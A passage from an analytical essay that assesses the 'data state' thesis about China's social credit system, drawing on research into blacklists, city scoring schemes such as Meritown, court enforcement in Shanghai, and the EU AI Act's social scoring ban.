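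The other data-driven programmes matter more to the prediction. MERICS describes separate police and security projects, such as the Integrated Joint-Operations Platform in Xinjiang, which are more invasive than social credit and have advanced faster with fewer restrictions. If officials connected them to social credit, they would provide most of the monitoring, so China might come close to being a data state even without a social credit system. Social credit would add a ready-made way for many agencies to punish the same person, using a label that none of them has to re-examine.

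### Eight private firms and a divided state

The central bank's refusal to license Sesame Credit and seven other private firms also complicates the idea that the state absorbs whatever data companies hold. The bank had given the firms six months from January 2015 to prepare. In April 2017 Wan Cunzhi, who ran its credit information bureau, explained why none had received a licence. According to Caixin Global's *Guinea-Pig Firms Slow to Help China Create Credit-Reporting System* (2017), he said each firm wanted to keep data within its own circle of businesses and belonged to a corporate group that might have a conflict of interest. The firms were also not fully familiar with the rules on collecting credit information.

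The bank and the planning commission also disagreed about what credit should cover, so "the state" in Cheung and Chen's argument was at least two institutions with different aims. MERICS adds that officials eventually excluded technology companies' data from the official system because they feared side effects and a public backlash, although these companies still won contracts to build its platforms.

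But the bank was still interested in the firms' data. In 2018 it licensed Baihang Credit, which collects data from online lenders and other nontraditional sources. According to Caixin Global's *New Personal Credit Agency Signs Up First Batch of Lenders* (2018), an industry association owns 36 per cent of Baihang and the same eight firms share the rest equally. The bank later licensed Pudao Credit. Xinhua's *China approves third firm on personal credit reporting* (2024) reports that it approved a third company in November 2024. In Cheung and Chen's view, the government controls both Baihang and Pudao in practice. On this reading, the bank objected to private companies controlling the ratings but was willing to let the data flow through agencies it could supervise.

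The reply is persuasive about lending but less so about blacklists, because Baihang and Pudao assess borrowers, and Cheung and Chen do not show that either supplies information to the authorities that blacklist people. The planning commission's agreements with companies are better evidence of a link. The central bank's rules also leave a gap. According to the People's Bank of China's *PBC Officials Answer Press Questions*, they do not apply when state bodies give information directly to banks as part of their duties, so an agency can pass a record to a lender without going through a licensed credit company.

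### Suining and the possibility of resistance

Cheung and Chen write that in a data state "resistance is impractical" because people's livelihoods depend on the system, and that Chinese citizens already have little choice but to engage with it. Yet they suspect that protests against Suining County's 2010 scoring scheme made cities with later schemes reluctant to punish low scorers.

According to Knight, residents started with 1,000 points and could lose 35 for breaking the one-child policy or 100 for spreading misinformation. Those above 970 got an A and those below 600 got a D. In March 2010, officials published the first results on the front page of a local newspaper, with names, addresses and scores. They were proud of the scheme and gave interviews to *Southern Metropolis Daily*, a newspaper known for investigations, which printed a scathing article. Other critics compared the grades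 to the "good citizen certificates" that Japanese forces had issued in occupied China.

Global Voices' *China County Citizens Subject to Moral Appraisal* (2010) collected reactions from the time, most of them hostile. An editor at Xinhua, the state news agency, wrote that ordinary people would be punished heavily for tiny mistakes while corrupt officials lived comfortably. One blogger pointed out that the poor were most likely to lose points for selling goods in forbidden areas or failing to repay a loan after an illness. The writer Yi Zhongtian defended the experiment as an answer to calls for the government to regulate society.

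Knight found that Suining officials kept the scheme, although English-language reports often say they abandoned it. The protest won a local concession, as officials removed the deductions for a handful of activities, but they did not tell the press exactly what they had changed.

In Cheung and Chen's defence, no individual resident of Suining could avoid a score by objecting to it, and the public campaign depended on newspapers that were free to attack a county government. Hangzhou's retreat over health scores shows that public anger could still work a decade later, but that was also a local proposal. The court's national blacklist has survived years of criticism. "Impractical" is a fair description of one debtor's chances of escaping that list, but it is too strong for public opposition to a local scheme.

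### The warning to democracies

Cheung and Chen worry that people in democracies will give away so much data that the state can eventually use it in a similar way to China, though they do not expect democracies to copy China's system. They draw on Byung-Chul Han, a Korean-born German philosopher who updates the panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's eighteenth-century design for a prison where inmates behave because a guard might be watching. In Han's "digital panopticon", people expose themselves willingly because sharing their thoughts and habits online feels like freedom.

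Han's idea helps explain why companies hold so much data, but the warning applies only if governments can also obtain it. Cheung and Chen's main example is PRISM, the American surveillance programme that Edward Snowden revealed in 2013. It gave intelligence agencies access to data held by Google, Facebook, Microsoft and other companies. Cheney-Lippold argues that the US government's software interpreted people's communications to decide whether they counted as foreigners without privacy rights, regardless of their formal citizenship. This is a clear case of a data self overriding a legal identity, and it relied more on inference than Chinese blacklists do. But Cheung and Chen accept that the government was only looking for potential terrorists, a much narrower aim than judging citizens' general conduct.

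During the pandemic, at least 27 governments used telecommunications data to track people's movements, and the European Union introduced a certificate that recorded vaccinations and test results for travel. The certificate made the freedom to travel depend on a health record, but it covered only one health risk, and tax offices and banks did not treat people as "untrustworthy" for being unvaccinated.

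These examples show that governments can get data that people gave to companies for other reasons, but not that such access leads to the kind of control in a data state. For that, a government would also need a general standard of good conduct, power to impose consequences in unrelated parts of life, and courts unable or unwilling to stop it. Most records in China's own system come from courts and government agencies, and the system did not develop through voluntary sharing. A democracy that wants to avoid a similar system should therefore pay as much attention to how its agencies share records with one another as to what people post online.

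The European Union's AI Act bans certain kinds of social scoring. BusinessWorld's *EU lays out guidelines on misuse of AI* reports that the ban has applied since 2 February 2025 and covers public and private bodies, including welfare agencies. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked* summarises the ban as covering AI systems that evaluate or classify people over time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics. The practice is illegal if it leads to unfavourable treatment in a context unrelated to the one the data came from, or to treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate to the behaviour. These tests closely match Cheung and Chen's objections to decontextualised evaluation and disproportionate punishment.

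However, the ban might not cover the practice they criticise most. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* lists the conditions that must all be met for the ban to apply, and the first is the use of an AI system. A program that only looks up identity numbers on a list compiled by officials may not qualify as one. A European government could try to use such a program to keep tax debtors off trains, and the debtors would have to challenge it under other laws, such as those on data protection and fundamental rights.

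## Other accounts of the system and evidence on how it works

In April 2026 the Australian National University's website showed 33 citations for *From Datafication to Data State*, as counted by Scopus, a database of academic literature. Works that cite the article may agree with it, dispute it or only mention it. In *Automated law enforcement* (2024), Zuo, a legal scholar at the University of Essex, cites it as background. Zuo lists "data state" with seven other "grand narratives" about social credit, neither adopts nor disputes it, and turns to interviews with people who run the system in Shanghai. In the introduction to a dissertation on the system, Knight cites Chen and Cheung's earlier article among works on whether big data projects strengthen or weaken the Party's control over society.

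*One data state, two data logics*, a chapter on China's data policy, does call China a "data state", but it uses the phrase for a country that is powerful in data and has to balance economic development, national security and social justice. Cheung and Chen use it for a state that governs people through their records. None of these works criticises or defends their concept at length. Research on how officials run the system is a harder test of the concept, although most of it was not written as a reply to them.

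### Rival concepts

Yu-Jie Chen, Ching-Fu Lin and Han-Wei Liu proposed "rule of trust" in 2018, as a contrast with the rule of law. Their concept is more useful than the data state for understanding what happens to legal rules when officials can punish someone for being untrustworthy. Cheung and Chen similarly describe social credit as a set of rules that overlaps with the legal system but stays separate from it, with its own standards and enforcement and limited ways to object. For example, "rule of trust" can account for a company losing a public contract because of a memorandum, without a theory of personal identity. The data state adds an account of how living under a social credit record affects a person.

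Xin Dai's concept of the "reputation state" describes social credit as a government's attempt to use reputation to solve problems of governance. Cheung and Chen reject this reading, arguing that reputation normally forms among people who deal with one another, whereas here the state sets the criteria and "trustworthiness" means how far the authorities trust the citizen. They have a point about who sets the standard, but Dai's concept explains public shaming better, since shaming works only if customers and neighbours care about the blacklist. Four front-line officials told Zuo that blacklists were especially effective in Shanghai because people there feared damage to their business reputation more than direct sanctions. Dai's concept explains the train ban less well, because the ban restricts debtors regardless of what their neighbours think.

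Cheung and Chen borrow a third term, "cybernetic citizenship", from Liav Orgad and Wessel Reijers. It describes citizenship that depends on continual scoring, so that people keep adjusting their conduct in response to their scores. The term fits a city that adds and deducts points better than it fits a blacklist, where one court judgment may be the only entry. It has therefore lost some relevance as cities have made scoring voluntary. The term "data state" covers both scores and lists but is vaguer about how either changes behaviour.

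Neither concept covers companies in much depth, though MERICS identifies them as the system's main targets. Cheung and Chen's contrast between the data self and the bio-self makes little sense for a firm, which has no life apart from its legal and commercial records. Lauren Yu-Hsin Lin and Curtis Milhaupt's concept of "surveillance state capitalism" is about companies.

Nicholas Loubere and Stefan Brehm question whether China needs a concept of its own. In *The Global Age of Algorithm* they object to press coverage that presents social credit as something only the Chinese Communist Party could have invented, and place it within a worldwide trend towards digital credit rating. Knight agrees that the system's parallels with others are far stronger than its differences, but considers its scope unparalleled in many ways. Knight traces its core idea, that records of past conduct help predict future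 risk, to credit-based economies abroad. The global account explains where the techniques came from, but Cheung and Chen better explain what changes when a government applies one standard of trustworthiness to debts, professional ethics and fire safety.

### Surveillance or shared paperwork

Much early research assumed that the system would work as officially planned. Liang and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing a Data-Driven Society*, described an emerging "surveillance infrastructure" that would use big data to monitor citizens and predict their trustworthiness. They wrote that it was on track to cover all 1.4 billion citizens by 2020, with rewards and punishments based on scores. *Datafication, dataveillance, and the social credit system as China's new normal* (2019) similarly analysed social credit as a tool of "data-driven authoritarianism". China never introduced the predicted national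 score, which weakens the forecast more than the underlying concern about state power.

Other researchers describe the system mainly as government offices pooling records they already had. *Automating Governance in China* contrasts advanced uses of artificial intelligence with some functions of social credit, which rely on traditional bureaucratic data collection. The China Story's *Is China's Social Credit System As We Know It Dead?* argues that the system deals more with economic activity than with politics or social life, and that English speakers misread its name. Planners changed "national credit system" to "social credit system" in 2002 to signal that society, not the government, would build it.

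Cheung and Chen take a position between these camps. They acknowledge that the system is fragmented and inconsistent, but deny that it is just a patchwork or an ordinary technique of government. They think its parts share the aim of judging people by the state's standard of trustworthiness and changing their behaviour through sanctions and rewards.

In the 28 model cities, MERICS found that between 70 and 90 per cent of blacklistings were of people or firms that had not complied with court judgments. The China Story reports a similar pattern nationally, with at least ten million citizens on some blacklist in 2024 and about nine million on the court's. For most blacklisted individuals, then, social credit is a way of enforcing debts, which weakens the claim that the state is using it to judge every aspect of life.

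Cities also dropped some of the most revealing data on daily behaviour. According to MERICS, Weihai excluded jaywalking, running red lights and parking fees from its scores, and Suzhou never carried out a plan to penalise video gamers using data from gaming platforms. MERICS based its analysis on a database of 1,456 national and provincial documents and about 1,000 from cities, supplemented by official records and news reports. The analysis is strong evidence against the existence of a single working system, but weaker evidence about the future, because Beijing has said it wants to fix the fragmentation.

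The most direct recent test of whether social credit strengthens Beijing's control and censorship of individuals is a doctoral dissertation from the University of Silesia in Poland, *Beyond Trust and Authoritarian Surveillance*. Szwajnoch (2025) analysed more than 400 Chinese documents and found that the system is "not potent" in doing so. Because it is built on existing laws, it supports what each field of government was already doing without adding much.

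Cheung and Chen worried about the internet regulator, which they saw "knitting a web" of punishments for untrustworthy users. Szwajnoch, however, discusses the internet blacklist under the heading "Lack of interest in execution". Cheung and Chen also worried about dossiers on students and professionals, which they expected to feed a profile of each person. Szwajnoch found many kinds of dossier, with unclear scope and use, and officials who had trouble sharing them even within one locality.

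Szwajnoch's explanation is that agencies look after their own interests. Each tends to shape its part of social credit to suit its existing work. This begins among the central ministries, despite Xi Jinping's efforts to centralise power. If that is right, the full integration that Cheung and Chen's prediction depends on will require more than better databases. Existing law already includes censorship, so a finding that social credit adds little control does not show that people are free of control. Szwajnoch, like Cheung and Chen, worked mainly from documents.

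Some local officials have been as puzzled by the system as the academics. The China Story recounts that when researchers asked officials in 2019 what social credit was, they said they couldn't figure it out and asked whether the researchers could tell them. It also reports that central authorities issued fewer new policy documents on the system in 2023 than in any year since 2014, and suggests that the system "as we know it" may be dying. The leadership's 23 measures of March 2025 make that suggestion look premature, but they are consistent with the article's observation that the more focused parts of the system, such as the court blacklist and risk ratings for companies, were still developing while citizen scoring declined.

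### What one model city scored

Chuncheng Liu and Akos Rona-Tas studied a county-level city of about a million people in northeast China, which they call Meritown. Their main source was the city's 2019 scoring regulation. They also read 45 other local documents, observed three communities and conducted over 100 interviews with residents and officials between 2019 and 2022. Stanford SCCEI's *Assessing China’s “National Model” Social Credit System*, a summary of their 2024 article, describes Meritown's scheme as covering the widest range of behaviour of any in China. About 19 of China's roughly 330 cities had such schemes, so Meritown is an extreme example of an uncommon practice.

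Every adult started with 1,000 points. The regulation contained 389 rules, 124 for rewards and 265 for penalties. The city sorted people into eight levels, from AAA to D. People at the top got benefits such as discounts on heating bills, while those at the bottom faced police monitoring. Traffic police, banks and other bodies supplied data, and village and neighbourhood committee staff reported everyday behaviour such as how people disposed of their rubbish.

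Liu and Rona-Tas checked the punishable acts against databases of Chinese law. Existing laws or regulations covered 66 per cent of them, and 83 per cent of the 71 severe offences that moved a person straight to a lower level. The 66 per cent gives some support to the view that social credit is a means of enforcing the law. The remaining third supports Cheung and Chen, who say that officials use "credit" to set moral and social standards without passing a law. Overlap with existing law does not fully answer their argument, because a drunk driver whom a court has already punished also drops a level and may lose benefits unrelated to driving. The percentages are shares of the rules and do not show how often officials applied each one.

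The political rules are harder to describe as law enforcement. Political conduct made up a quarter of the severe offences, the largest share of any category, and two-thirds of the political offences involved petitioning the local government. Petitioning is legal, but local officials often discourage it. Officials were using the score to deter complaints about themselves, which is better evidence for the surveillance reading than anything about databases or software.

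Stanford SCCEI also gives what may be the clearest example of decontextualised evaluation in this research. In Meritown, people gained 50 points for 300 hours of volunteering and lost 50 for abusing a family member, so one cancelled out the other. The scale leaves out the victim, the injury and the intent, which a court would ask about. Cheung and Chen's objection that it makes unlike things comparable applies here.

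In Meritown, rules aimed at rural residents accounted for 28 per cent of penalties and only 6 per cent of reward opportunities, while those aimed at urban residents accounted for 12 per cent of penalties and 48 per cent of reward opportunities. Government employees had more ways to earn points but also faced closer scrutiny, including penalties for playing cards at work, and had to earn bonus points each year to remain eligible for promotion. The local state was therefore also using the score to discipline its own staff, whereas Cheung and Chen write of the state on one side and the citizen on the other.

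These findings describe rules written in 2019. The China Story notes that in July of that year the planning commission said local scores could bring rewards but not penalties. Many experiments ended in later years. Meritown shows what officials did when they were free to act as they chose, but not whether they still do it or would do it again.

### How debtors get onto the list and off it

Zuo interviewed 15 people in Shanghai in April 2021, finding them through personal and professional contacts. They included two judges who worked as court administrators, a local legislator, government officials, and managers and employees of companies tied to the state. None was interviewed as a debtor on the list. Zuo did not record most of the conversations but took nearly verbatim notes. Shanghai has stronger courts than most Chinese cities and has worked on social credit for longer, so its problems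 may well be worse elsewhere.

The interviews largely confirm Cheung and Chen's description of semi-automated punishment. Once a judge has listed a debtor, the rest of the process runs on simple code, with little machine learning or heavy statistics. The debtor can object only through the courts, starting with the one that made the listing. That court has 15 days to review an application for correction, and if it refuses, the debtor has ten days to go to a higher court. The restrictions continue in the meantime. Zuo imagines a listed single mother who has to fly across the country to see her child in hospital, but nobody at the airport has the authority to let her board.

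Judges may also list debtors less carefully than the rules suggest. The Supreme People's Court's rules mainly target debtors who can pay but refuse, but Zuo found that most entries cite a catch-all category, "other situations", with limited evidence. A senior official complained that when judges could not enforce a case, they "just throw it" into the list, and called this an excuse for lazy government. If that is common, the list does not reliably separate debtors who refuse to pay from those who cannot, even when they are first listed. The evidence is thin because it rests on one official's view and Zuo's checks of the public list, but the official had no obvious reason to make the system look worse than it was.

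Getting off the list was also difficult. The two judges said that a listed case could be closed only through the Supreme People's Court in Beijing, and that they had wanted local judges to handle the details but found this infeasible. They preferred an approach that some courts in Hangzhou were trying, in which the court vouches for debtors so that they can keep trading and earn the money to repay. The system's rigidity supports Cheung and Chen's claim that automation removes discretion, and the attempts to get round it show officials inside the system trying to restore that discretion.

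Zuo concludes that code cannot replace law, because automated sanctions work only while people accept the legal rules and social norms behind them. The senior official's worry about "institutional capacity" was that if more than about 3 per cent of the population were blacklisted, people would get used to it and the list would stop deterring them. The court's list had 7,503,034 entries in June 2022, or about 0.5 per cent of the population (Zuo's article gives 0.05 per cent, apparently by mistake). A news report based on a private database counted everyone listed between 2013 and 2021, including people since removed, and put the share at 1.2 per cent in Zhejiang Province and 0.92 per cent in Shanghai.

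Cheung and Chen do not consider this problem. They expect the data self to gain power as the system grows. The official expected the opposite, at least for blacklists, because a label is less shameful when many respectable people have it. A travel ban would still work on someone who felt no shame, so the two predictions conflict only over the label's social and moral effects. Interviews with the people who run the list cannot show which prediction is right about those effects, and the study provides no direct evidence on whether debtors come to organise their lives around their records.

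### Whether blacklisting changes behaviour

Several of Zuo's interviewees believed that the lists worked, and the senior official said that more people were complying with judgments. A much larger study supports them. In *Shamed by the State*, a paper presented at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, Huang analysed more than 40 million blacklist records from 2015 to 2024. Cities began their social credit pilots at different times, so Huang could compare changes in violations between cities that had started and cities that had not. This staggered difference-in-differences design removes trends that affect all cities alike. Huang found that rule violations fell significantly after a city adopted a pilot.

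The seminar abstract does not give the size of the fall, and a drop of 1 per cent would lead to a very different view of what the system achieves than a drop of 30 per cent. The comparison also depends on the pilot cities having otherwise followed the same trend as the rest, but governments do not choose pilot cities at random. If the figures for violations come from the authorities' own records, a city that became more reluctant to record misconduct would look like one where people behaved better. Cities may have become more reluctant after 2020, when Beijing told agencies to blacklist people only for serious violations.

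Taken at face value, the result supports Cheung and Chen's view that the system can alter behaviour, which their legal method could not establish. It equally supports officials' defence of blacklists as a way to get people to obey the law. It does not distinguish between a person who stops selling fake medicine and one who lives in fear of a bad record, and only the second is what Cheung and Chen mean by the data self dominating the bio-self. A deterrent effect also does not rebut Chen's later argument about blame, because an effective deterrent can still punish someone who did nothing blameworthy.

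Huang also followed blacklisted companies and their executives, and found that the companies had difficulty leaving the market. If blacklisting makes it harder for bad firms to close down, rather than driving them out of business, some may be stuck with a record they can neither repair nor leave behind, much like the debtors whom the Hangzhou courts were trying to help.

There is also some evidence of fear. MERICS cites a survey by *China Youth Daily*, a state newspaper, in which 83.9 per cent of respondents were afraid of being blacklisted without knowing it. This fits Cheung and Chen's complaint that people cannot see or control their records. But fear reported in a survey does not show that people live differently, and The China Story reports that German journalists who visited Rongcheng, once the best-known scoring city, in 2024 found that residents no longer cared about collecting points.
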